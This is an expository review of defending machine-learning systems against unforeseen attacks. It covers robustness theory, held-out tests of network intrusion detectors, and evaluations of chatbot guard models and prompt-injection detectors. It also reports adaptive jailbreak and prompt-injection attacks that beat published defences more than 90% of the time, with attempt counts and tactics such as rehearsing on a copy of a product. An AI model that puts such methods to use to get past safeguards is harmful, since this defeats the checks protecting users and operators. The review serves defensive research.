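*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) precisely defines the difference between foreseen and unforeseen attackers. An attacker is foreseen if everything it can do lies within the set of attacks used for training. Such an attacker cannot cause a higher average loss than the defender has already allowed for, because the maximum over part of a set never exceeds the maximum over all of it. An unforeseen attacker can do everything in that set and more, so the loss is at least as high as the defender allowed for, and in general there is no limit on how much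 higher it can be.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that the formula also assumes sound training data, so adversarial training may leave a backdoor undetected.

Even inside A, the protection is less certain than the formula suggests. Developers usually cannot compute the maximum for a neural network, so they run an attack program and train on the worst input it finds, though a better program might find a worse one. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes a model trained on handwritten digits to resist three gradient-based attacks. The model seemed to withstand all three, but its accuracy was only 52% against attacks that did not use gradients. It had partly learned to produce misleading gradients, which defeated the gradient-based attacks without making wrong answers any harder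 to cause.

### Two models and two attacks

Training against one attack can select a model that another attack breaks, as a simplified version of an example analysed by Tramèr and Boneh shows. A model takes 100 numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Model 1 gives the first number a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, while Model 2 gives every number a weight of 0.1. In the case considered here, the first number is 0.5, each of the other 99 is about 0.045, and any score above 0 is correct. The numbers total 5, so both models score 0.5.

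A concentrated attack lowers the first input by 0.6. A diffuse attack lowers every input by 0.06.

| | Unaltered | Concentrated attack | Diffuse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 (wrong) | 0.44 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.1 (wrong) |
| Average of the two models | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Both attacks have a Euclidean length of 0.6 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). But defenders often set limits that allow one and exclude the other. If A allows each input to change by at most 0.06, it contains the diffuse attack but not the concentrated one. The worst score that any change in A can produce is then 0.44 for model 1 and −0.1 for model 2, so a defender will choose model 1, which the concentrated attack breaks. If A instead limits the sum of all the changes to 0.6, the defender will choose model 2 for the same reason, and the diffuse attack breaks it.

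The last row of the table shows that the average of the two models withstands both attacks. It has a weight of 0.55 on the first input and 0.05 on each of the others. A defender who knew about both attacks would choose it, but one who knew only about the diffuse attack would have no reason to, because model 1 withstands that attack by a wider margin. In this example, the defender fails only because they don't know about the other attack.

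However, knowing both attacks does not always help. In Tramèr and Boneh's own version, one strong feature usually matches the correct answer, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. One attack can reverse the strong feature, and the other can reverse the correlation of all the weak ones. Suppose the first attack is used on a positive case and the second on a negative case. In both, the strong feature then points to "negative" and the weak ones to "positive", so no classifier can tell the two cases apart. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. They add that such data are much simpler than real data, so the proof does not show that evasion examples are inevitable in practice.

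### The disadvantage of committing first

The example can also be treated as a game in which the defender must choose either model 1 or model 2 and the attacker either the concentrated or the diffuse attack. The side that chooses second, after seeing the other's choice, always wins, because the attacker can pick the attack that defeats the chosen model and the defender can pick the model that withstands the chosen attack. For any pair of choices, the losing side could win by switching, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, which *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines as a pair of choices that neither side has any incentive to change.

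The defender can do better by tossing a coin to choose between the two classifiers for each input, after the attacker has settled on a change. Either attack then works half the time. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) start from a similar pair of classifiers and prove more generally that the order of play does not matter if both sides may randomise, because a defender who commits first to a set of probabilities can get as close as desired to the loss of moving second.

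Randomising between models gives limited protection against a zero-day attack. The theorem assumes a fixed limit on how far the attacker may move an input, and randomising does not help against a change that beats every model. In the example, an attacker allowed a change of Euclidean length 0.68 instead of 0.6 could push all 100 inputs just below zero, and both models would fail regardless of the coin toss. Repeated tries also help the attacker, since at least one of ten succeeds in 99.9% of cases if the coin is tossed afresh each time.

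A deployed defence normally has to move first. The developer releases a trained model, and attackers can then study it for as long as it stays in use. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) notes that evasion favours the attacker for this reason, and describes a case in which the attacker has to move first instead. Fawkes is a program that subtly alters people's photographs before they post them, so that a facial-recognition model trained on those photographs will later fail to recognise those people. Its users are the attackers, in the sense that they are poisoning somebody's training data, but they cannot re-alter a photograph that a company has already copied. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021, but a recognition model published in March 2021 already defeated it. The disadvantage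 therefore comes from moving first and would affect either side.

The developer of a language model also has to move before the attacker, even though the model replies only after receiving the attacker's prompt. The developer fixes the model's weights before any prompt arrives, and those weights determine how it will reply to each one. *MAGIC* (2026) models jailbreaking as a game in which the attacker chooses a prompt and the defender chooses a reply after seeing it. At the equilibrium the paper aims for, the defender gives the best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker is not expected to send. The developer therefore has to prepare the model for all of these prompts in advance.

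A developer can respond to an attack by updating the model, as in the arms race between spammers and spam filters that Biggio and Roli describe. But the attacker can then study each new countermeasure, and a developer who only reacts updates the model only after an attack has appeared.

### Too many attacks to list

Defenders can't prepare for every prompt by listing the dangerous ones, because there are too many possible prompts to check. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for OpenAI's open-weight models, so there are 201,088²⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁶, possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

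Almost all of those prompts are gibberish, so the figure is too high for a fair argument. To estimate how hard it is to guess a model's text, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) assumed that only the 1,000 most likely tokens need checking at each step. That leaves 10⁶⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Even with only ten plausible tokens at each step, there would be 10²⁰ prompts. A machine that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to get through them, and real prompts are often hundreds of tokens long.

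If one in a trillion of the 10⁶⁰ prompts were a jailbreak, there would be 10⁴⁸ jailbreaks, and blocking a billion of them would make no noticeable difference.

Learned models do not work from a complete list of possible inputs. An image classifier recognises cats in photographs taken after it was trained, and a model that has learned to refuse some jailbreaks may refuse others like them. The number of possible attacks therefore rules out a defence that lists them all, but a defence could still generalise from examples.

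Generalising is harder against an attacker, though, because an attacker, unlike someone photographing cats, chooses inputs that the classifier will get wrong. Suppose a language model fails on one in a billion of the 10⁶⁰ prompts. Ordinary users would almost never run into a failure by chance, but an attacker would have 10⁵¹ failing prompts to look for. Standard safety training uses a fixed set of examples and leaves the model open to jailbreaks and prompt injections that are not among them, according to *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025). A filter is not guaranteed to catch the rest either, since *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that, under a continuity assumption, no wrapper that preserves a model's usefulness eliminates every failure.

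### A bound on the damage from an unforeseen attack

Any protection against new attacks therefore has to come from generalisation, and Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal looked for conditions under which it would. They divide a classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a final step that turns those numbers into scores. For any perturbation set N, they define the variation of h as

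V(h, N) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ].

This is the greatest distance between the features of two altered versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. Let T be the set that the attacker really uses, with A inside it. Then

(loss over T) − (loss over A) ≤ ρ σ V(h, T),

where ρ and σ are limits on how steeply the loss and the final step can respond to a change. The idea is that if no change in T moves the features far, none can raise the loss by much.

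But the right-hand side contains T, which the defender doesn't know. The researchers therefore introduce an expansion function, s, to relate the variation over A, which the defender can measure, to the variation over T. It must satisfy V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, A)) for every feature extractor h the defender might end up with, and it must shrink to zero as V(h, A) does. If such a function exists, a defender who reduces the variation over A also lowers the upper bound on the variation over T, without knowing T.

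Sometimes no expansion function exists. For example, if the defender trains only on unaltered inputs, V(h, A) is zero for every model, so it can't be used to learn anything about T. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for linear feature extractors, under a technical condition, when the limits on the size of a change are like those in the two-model example. That function simply multiplies V(h, A) by a constant.

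Even then, the guarantee can be too weak to help. If A allows each input of model 1 to move up or down by 0.06, the score can range from 0.44 to 0.56, a variation of 0.12. If T also allows changes that add up to 0.6, the score can range from −0.1 to 1.1, a variation of 1.2. For a linear score, the variation under this T is always at most ten times the variation under this A, so the guarantee holds, but the concentrated attack still produces a wrong answer.

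The bound suggests a change to the training formula, which is to add a penalty for variation over the known set:

average over training examples of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ max over x′, x″ in A(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ ].

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on small photographs in ten categories, with A limiting how much each pixel could change. They then tested it against larger pixel changes, slight spatial distortions and recolouring. Adding the penalty raised the share of images classified correctly under every one of these attacks from 2.48% to 12.59%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images considerably, from 82.83% to 72.91%. The penalty therefore carried some protection over, but the classifier still got most images wrong under at least one attack.

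The researchers acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and that nobody has shown whether expansion functions exist for neural networks. They measured variation in 315 saved versions of their models for each of two training attacks, and a linear expansion function with a fairly small slope covered all of them. That is encouraging for the four pairs of sets they compared, but those pairs could not include an attack that nobody has thought of. The penalty can also favor the wrong model. In the example, a defender who knew only the diffuse attack would again prefer model 1, because its score varies by 0.12 over that set and model 2's by 1.2.

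*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) later removed the assumption that the new set contains the old one, which often fails for real attacks, including the concentrated and diffuse ones. The paper's bound on the gap between two attacks depends on how far each can move the model's outputs from their original values. The defender still can't calculate this bound in advance, because one of those distances depends on the unknown attack.

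### Learning without knowing the perturbation set

Even if nobody can write down the attacker's set of perturbations, the defender may still be able to learn about it. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) compares three kinds of access to that set and shows what each can guarantee.

The most powerful is a perfect attack oracle. Given a model and a labelled example, it either confirms that no allowed change fools the model on that example or returns one that does. A simple procedure then works:

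1. Check every training example with the oracle.
2. Whenever the oracle returns a successful attack, add it to the data with the correct label and update the model.
3. Repeat until the oracle finds nothing on a complete pass.

The procedure has to stop if the family of rules the learner chooses from has a finite Littlestone dimension. That dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when some rule in the family is always right and the learner answers cases one at a time, seeing the correct answer after each one. Each attack the oracle returns is one such mistake, so the number of attacks is limited. With enough training examples, the finished model also resists the same kinds of change on new inputs.

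Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner must query the oracle even if it knows exactly how unaltered inputs are distributed, because the same inputs are compatible with many different perturbation sets. For a family of 1,025 rules that each place a cut-off at a different point on a line, they show that the learner needs at least five queries in the worst case. This minimum grows without limit as cut-offs are added, so if the cut-off can be any real number, no finite number of queries is always enough.

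The guarantee is weaker when the attacker is imperfect, as the programs used in adversarial training are. The learner can become robust to that particular attacker, provided that the attacker doesn't change and that some rule in the family withstands it. A stronger attacker using the same perturbation set may still succeed much more often. Most developers who train a model and then ship it are in this position.

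In the last kind of access, the learner faces a real attacker and learns from each successful attack. Here the guarantee does cover arbitrary new attacks, because the total number that succeed cannot exceed the family's Littlestone dimension if some rule in the family resists them all. But the defender learns only by being attacked successfully, and has to notice each success, find the correct answer and update the model. Montasser and colleagues suggest that this may be realistic for models that run in the cloud or receive regular updates.

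None of this protects a system before a zero-day attack first appears. Building a perfect oracle requires knowing the perturbation set, meaning the changes an attacker can make. An attack program implements an attack that somebody has already invented, and a live attacker provides information only by attacking. Montasser and colleagues conclude that learning the perturbation set takes resources, which researchers should account for.

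### Why some protection transfers anyway

Training against known attacks therefore does not guarantee protection against unknown ones. Some protection may still transfer, because a model may behave well outside A even though training does not constrain its behaviour there.

Lowering the first ten inputs by 0.19 each is another change with a Euclidean length of about 0.6. Neither of the two models was chosen with this change in mind, yet both still score 0.31 and answer correctly. Almost any change of that length fails to cause an error. A change in a random direction typically moves either score by about 0.06, but an error requires a move of 0.5. Far less than a billionth of all directions are harmful. An attack designed without regard to the model would probably miss them, but an adaptive attacker searches for them.

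In some cases, protection can also be proved to transfer. Tramèr and Boneh considered an attacker who mixes two known kinds of change, for example by applying half of the concentrated attack and half of the diffuse one. The mixture may lie outside both sets of changes used in the defender's training. For a linear model, it lowers the score by the average of the drops from the two full attacks, which can't exceed the larger drop. A linear model that withstands both attacks therefore withstands every such mixture. In the table, the model withstands the mixture with a score of 0.17. The result does not extend to every pair of attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that, for some linear models, mixing small pixel changes with small rotations and shifts of the image makes a stronger attack than either kind alone.

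Attacks on language models may have more in common than the number of possible prompts suggests. A jailbreak has to express a harmful request in a form the model can still interpret, and some researchers have found structure that many jailbreaks share. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a model's measured robustness limits its vulnerability to small, local changes in the input. The proof does not cover jailbreaks and prompt injections, which may change the text completely, but the paper notes that models less robust to small changes are often more vulnerable to these attacks too.

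## How much protection is lost when the attack is new?

Nobody can test a defence on a truly unknown attack, so researchers use stand-ins, such as held-out attacks or attackers who try to break a finished defence. Results range from no measurable loss of protection to almost total loss. Much of that range comes from the choice of stand-in, so a figure means little without a description of the test.

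For a detector, the loss is the detection rate on known attacks minus the detection rate on the stand-in, with both measured at the same false-positive rate. For a model meant to resist attacks rather than detect them, the loss is the rise in the attack success rate.

### Five stand-ins for an unknown attack

| Stand-in | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attack families | Detection of a whole category of attack that was absent from training | Attacks unlike any recorded family |
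| Private prompts | Performance on prompts that cannot have been in the training data | The effect of novelty alone, if the new prompts are also harder or differently written |
| Later data | Performance after both attacks and ordinary use have changed | Most kinds of novelty, because later attacks are mostly old ones |
| Adaptive attackers | Whether a determined search finds a way through | How many real attackers would search that hard |
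| Human testers | What inventive people find in a limited time | Anything that depends on more skill, time or motivation than these testers had |

The tests can understate the loss, because a real zero-day attack may differ more from known attacks than any of these stand-ins do. They can also overstate it, for instance if a researcher writes new prompts specifically to get past guard models and compares the results with scores on older, easier prompts.

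### Held-out attacks on intrusion detectors

The best-controlled measurement comes from network intrusion detectors. Zaro's original plan was to use altered and mixed versions of known attacks as artificial zero-day attacks, with held-out attack families added only to check that the artificial attacks behaved like new ones. They did not, and the mismatch became the paper's subject.

The traffic came from a corrected edition of CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection recorded over five days. After removing duplicates, Zaro had about 1.7 million flows, each summarising one network connection in 82 numbers, such as its duration and the sizes of its packets. The attacks belonged to six families: denial-of-service (DoS) attacks, which overload a server; distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which do so from many machines at once; port scans, which look for services that a machine exposes; brute-force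 attacks, which guess passwords; traffic from hijacked computers (botnets); and attacks on websites.

Two of the four detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, each of which sorts flows through a series of yes-or-no questions about their numbers. The other two, a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer, are neural networks. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless flows, then ran two tests. In the first, an attacker could alter the 42 numbers that attackers can plausibly influence, with a limit of about a factor of two for a typical number. In the second, Zaro retrained the detector without one family, measured how many of that family's flows it caught, and repeated this for each family.

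The table gives detection rates in percent, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The seed determines which flows are used for training and how the model is initialized.

| | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, unaltered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Known attacks, altered | 99.7 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| Held-out DoS | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
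| Held-out DDoS | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Held-out port scans | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Held-out brute force | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Held-out botnets | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Held-out web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Average of held-out families | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

The alterations lowered detection rates by at most nine percentage points, while removing a family from training lowered them by between 24 and 77 points on average. Resistance to alteration did not reliably predict which detector would handle a new family best. XGBoost and the random forest withstood altered attacks equally well, but XGBoost caught only about half as many held-out ones. Mixing attacks was also a poor substitute for testing on a new family. When Zaro averaged the numerical features of flows from two different families, the detectors still caught between 70.6% and 94.8%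 of the resulting flows.

The detectors might have scored well on altered traffic only because the attack was weak, so Zaro also ran an exact solver on the two tree-based detectors. The solver searched all the alterations the attacker was allowed to make to a sample of flows. For at least 99.8% of those flows, no permitted alteration would escape detection. The tree-based detectors were therefore robust to this attacker, but they still missed many attacks from unfamiliar families.

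All four detectors caught DDoS attacks without having trained on them, probably because the training data still included DoS attacks, which look similar. But the neural networks caught only about 4% of DoS attacks after training on DDoS. Whether a held-out attack family is really new to a detector therefore depends on what that detector learned from related attacks, and researchers can't determine this from how similar the attacks seem.

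The averages also hide large differences between seeds. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of held-out botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans with two seeds and about a quarter with the other three. The architecture, data source and training procedure stayed the same each time. A company that trains one detector and tests it on one new attack family could easily get a reassuring result by luck.

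Zaro also tried two detectors that learn only from harmless traffic and flag whatever looks unusual. Training on the wrong attacks cannot mislead these detectors, because they train on none, but one caught an average of only 10.5% of attack flows and the other 4.6%. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attack has to look more unusual than 99% of harmless traffic, which itself includes many unusual connections. Zaro also let the tree-based detectors flag flows they were unsure about, in addition to those they classified as attacks. This raised XGBoost's average on held-out families to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's to 67.0%.

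### Why a good average score can hide the loss

The two detectors trained only on harmless traffic look much better under another common measure, AUROC, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90. AUROC is the ranking score from the backdoor tests, and here it is the chance that a random attack outscores a random harmless input. It covers every possible threshold, including those that nobody would use because they produce far too many false alarms.

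Suppose every attack scores higher than 95% of harmless flows but lower than the other 5%. The AUROC is then 0.95, a high score, but at a 1% false-positive rate the detector catches none of the attacks. To catch them, the operator would have to accept a 5% false-positive rate, or about 50,000 false alarms on a network with a million connections a day. Zaro found a real case close to this, in which XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 and a detection rate of 10% on held-out port scans.

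### How far the intrusion results reach

Zaro again found a gap on a second collection, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but its size was different. Average detection of held-out families was 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN, while all three detectors caught more than 96% of altered known attacks. XGBoost caught every held-out brute-force flow in this collection, compared with 4% in the first. It seems fairly certain that detectors lose some protection when the attack is new, but there is no general figure for the loss, even for one detector and one kind of attack.

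The gap also persisted on later data. Zaro retrained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family's traffic and tested them on the rest. Detection of known families fell only slightly, to 96.2% for the 1D-CNN and above 99% for the two tree-based detectors. Average detection of held-out families fell to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the 1D-CNN. The detectors also flagged between 1.4% and 1.6% of the later harmless traffic instead of the intended 1%. All the traffic came from the same five days, so this test is milder than what a detector faces over a year of use.

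These results have other limits. Zaro altered the numbers that describe a flow, not real packets, and most of the altered flows were internally inconsistent (for example, the bytes per second no longer matched the total bytes and the duration). Correcting the inconsistencies hardly changed the results. The web-attack test had only 32 flows per seed. The averages give each family equal weight. Weighting by the number of flows raises the random forest to 85.1% and XGBoost to 70.0%, because the easily caught DoS and DDoS attacks then dominate the average. Zaro tested no defences, so adversarial training or better methods for handling unfamiliar inputs might narrow the gap.

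### New prompts for guard models

Guard models for chatbots appear to lose even more, although part of the published loss comes from how the test was built. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Young scored each guard by accuracy, the share of all prompts that it correctly flagged as harmful or allowed as harmless.

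Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concluded that all the models did substantially worse on new attacks, and recommended judging guards mainly by how well they generalise.

That comparison reflects both the newness of the attacks and the share of harmless prompts, because the public set included many harmless prompts and the new set hardly any. The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, but its results by category are consistent with 500 harmless prompts among the 1,300 public ones and 10 among the 145 new ones. With those counts, a guard that allows nearly everything would score close to 40% on the public set and about 7% on the new set, even if it recognised new attacks as well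 as public ones.

Young also reports each guard's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, which allows a rough estimate of its performance on harmful prompts alone. The last column below gives ranges because the paper does not report each guard's results on the 10 new harmless prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
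|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | about 90 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | about 84 | 37–44 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | about 33 | 24–32 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | about 22 | 19–27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | about 50 | 46–53 |

Qwen3Guard lost most of its ability to recognise attacks when the prompts were new, and WildGuard lost about half. LlamaGuard-3-8B probably lost none, despite its published gap of 26 points, because it had also missed most of the public attacks. The new set has only 145 prompts, so each accuracy figure for it has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

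Granite-Guardian's small drop does not make it a good guard either. It recognised about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and misjudged about a third of the harmless ones, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. In 11.1% of cases it responded to the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Its accuracy on the new prompts was still the second highest among the nine guards for which Young lists both scores. But a guard that flags so much harmless text catches some new attacks just by flagging a lot, and the comparison did not hold the false-positive rate fixed.

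Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, so a score of 91% would partly reflect memorization. Their real protection would then have been below 91% from the start, and the loss from novelty would be smaller than it looks. This is plausible because the public collections had been available for some time, but Young acknowledges that the data cannot prove it.

The new prompts also differed in style. Most of the public ones were open requests for something harmful, while many of the new ones were framed as ordinary business or research. One of Young's examples of a new prompt is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving away access), which a guard could reasonably allow. A better test for memorisation would use new prompts in the same style as the public ones, so that only their novelty differed.

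### Detectors moved to unfamiliar data

Researchers can largely rule out memorisation by training their own detectors. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections and removed any overlap with the test data. They then tested the detectors on familiar data (other prompts from the same collections) and on three test sets from elsewhere, and compared the results.

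At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector based on the language model DeBERTa caught 74.4% of attacks in the familiar data and 33.7% in the main unfamiliar set. A detector based on a similar model, RoBERTa, caught fewer of the familiar attacks (55.1%) but more of the unfamiliar ones (43.6%). But the familiar test set had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate allowed no false alarms, and a single odd prompt could change the result a lot. DeBERTa's 74.4% also varied by about 12 points between training runs.

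No detector was best on every test set. On one that paired prompt injections with harmless prompts containing suspicious-looking words, a simple model based on word frequencies had the best balance of correct decisions. LLM Guard, a ready-made security product that Akinrele and Gowda tested without retraining, caught none of the attacks in that set at a 1% false-positive rate. On a more conventional set of prompt injections, LLM Guard caught more attacks at that rate than the researchers' own detectors in the same comparison.

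These drops reflect changes in the harmless prompts as well as the new attacks. If a detector gives high scores to unfamiliar harmless text, its operator must raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, and the detector then misses more attacks. The figures may understate this problem, because Akinrele and Gowda used each test set's own results to find the detection rate at 1% false alarms, whereas the operator of a real detector has to choose the threshold before seeing the new traffic.

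### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Defences do far worse against attacks designed to defeat them than against the new attacks in the tests so far, which nobody had tailored to a particular detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

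Some of the defences added instructions to the prompt, some retrained the model on examples of attacks, some used a separate detector, and some relied on a check whose details the attacker was not supposed to know. Against MetaSecAlign, one of the retrained models, the benchmark's standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated scoring can count an attack as successful when it has only fooled the scorer.

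Many of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office or travel tasks while an attacker plants text to divert it. The table gives attack success rates for two models, first with AgentDojo's fixed attack and then with an automated search limited to 800 attempts per scenario. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of a prompt, PIGuard is a detector, and MELON compares the agent's behaviour over two runs.

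| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the search succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have looked perfect on the standard test when added to this model. Some of the defences did help against the search, but sometimes the model completed far fewer legitimate tasks. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of them instead of 74%.

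Nasr and colleagues did not test defences in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail against these in most of their chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks.

Nasr and colleagues tuned and scaled up existing ideas rather than proposing a fundamentally new kind of attack, so in one respect this was hardly a test of zero-day attacks. Their attacks were mostly new inputs, produced by known methods and aimed at a particular defence. A defence can therefore lose almost all its measured protection without anyone inventing a really new method. The drop in protection on a held-out attack family measures how a defence copes with attacks made without regard to it, whereas an adaptive test measures whether someone who targets the defence can make it fail.

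Passing an adaptive test doesn't prove a defense is safe either, because another attacker may succeed where this one failed. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and cash prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search had attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The 100% is the combined result of a crowd, with up to several hundred people trying each scenario, while the search had one run at each. It therefore doesn't show that people are better attackers than programs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would improve considerably with several independent runs. The result does show that a defence can withstand a strong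 automated attack and still be broken by someone in a large enough crowd, which is roughly the situation a popular chatbot faces.

The results look very different when individual submissions are counted. Against a detector called PromptGuard, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model behind it. For five of the six models, that share was higher than without the detector. The detector is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the share probably depended on who took part and how often they resubmitted failed attempts, which makes it a poor measure of a defence.

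### Do such attackers exist outside the laboratory?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that the computation an attack requires can protect a system, as it does in encryption, where an attack may need more than anyone can perform. But they argue that a defence lacks that kind of security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

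Real attackers usually have a harder time than this. The search used the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial product may well not reveal. A provider can limit the number of attempts or close an account after a suspicious series. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page may never find out whether a stranger's assistant followed it. Many attackers have no particular victim in mind and will move on to an easier one. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. A fixed set of old attacks may be a reasonable model of those.

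On the other hand, most of the successful attacks did not need great resources. Where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The largest median for any combination in the study was 110. Attacks could also succeed without inside knowledge. Against MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% with full details. The people in the competition did not know whether a defence was present.

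An attacker can often avoid the other obstacles by practising on a separate copy of the system. Someone who wants to divert a company's email assistant can buy the same product, refine the attack against it and send the victim only the version that worked. The adaptive results are therefore a reasonable forecast for any defence that attackers can obtain and have a strong reason to break, but they are too pessimistic for the average attack on the average user. Tests of this kind can't show how many attackers have that access and motivation.

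### What developers report for current models

Nasr and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones are harder to attack. Some of the evidence is in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of jailbreaks aimed at getting forbidden help with cyberattacks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold reduction. OpenAI also describes Astra as more robust in longer exchanges, citing offline tests and jailbreak testing by people inside and outside the company.

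How much of that improvement would carry over to a new jailbreak depends on how closely the test resembled the training, and readers cannot judge that from a refusal rate alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) at least separates fixed jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. Separating them matters more as models improve, because a score based only on fixed jailbreaks would have missed most of the remaining risk in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*.

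For prompt injection, the setting and the number of attempts can matter more than which model is attacked. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

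If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, ten attempts would succeed about 86% of the time and 200 would succeed almost always. The measured 78.6% is lower, presumably because the model resisted nearly every attempt in some scenarios and failed quickly in others. If a developer publishes only the single-attempt rate, readers can't calculate from it how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

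Later models have done better. Anthropic reported in a June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In a review of that card, Digital Applied (2026) puts the success rate of adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks at 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk this implies depends on what the 0.41% measures. If it is the chance of success on each attempt, an attacker with 200 independent tries would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the same attacker would almost always fail.

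## Can a model be trained to resist attacks it has never met?

Training can protect a model against some unknown attacks, if they have enough in common with what the training covered. Each attempt to widen that protection depends on an assumption about the unknown attack, for example that the altered image will look the same to a person, or that the attack will reuse known techniques.

### Searching for attacks during training

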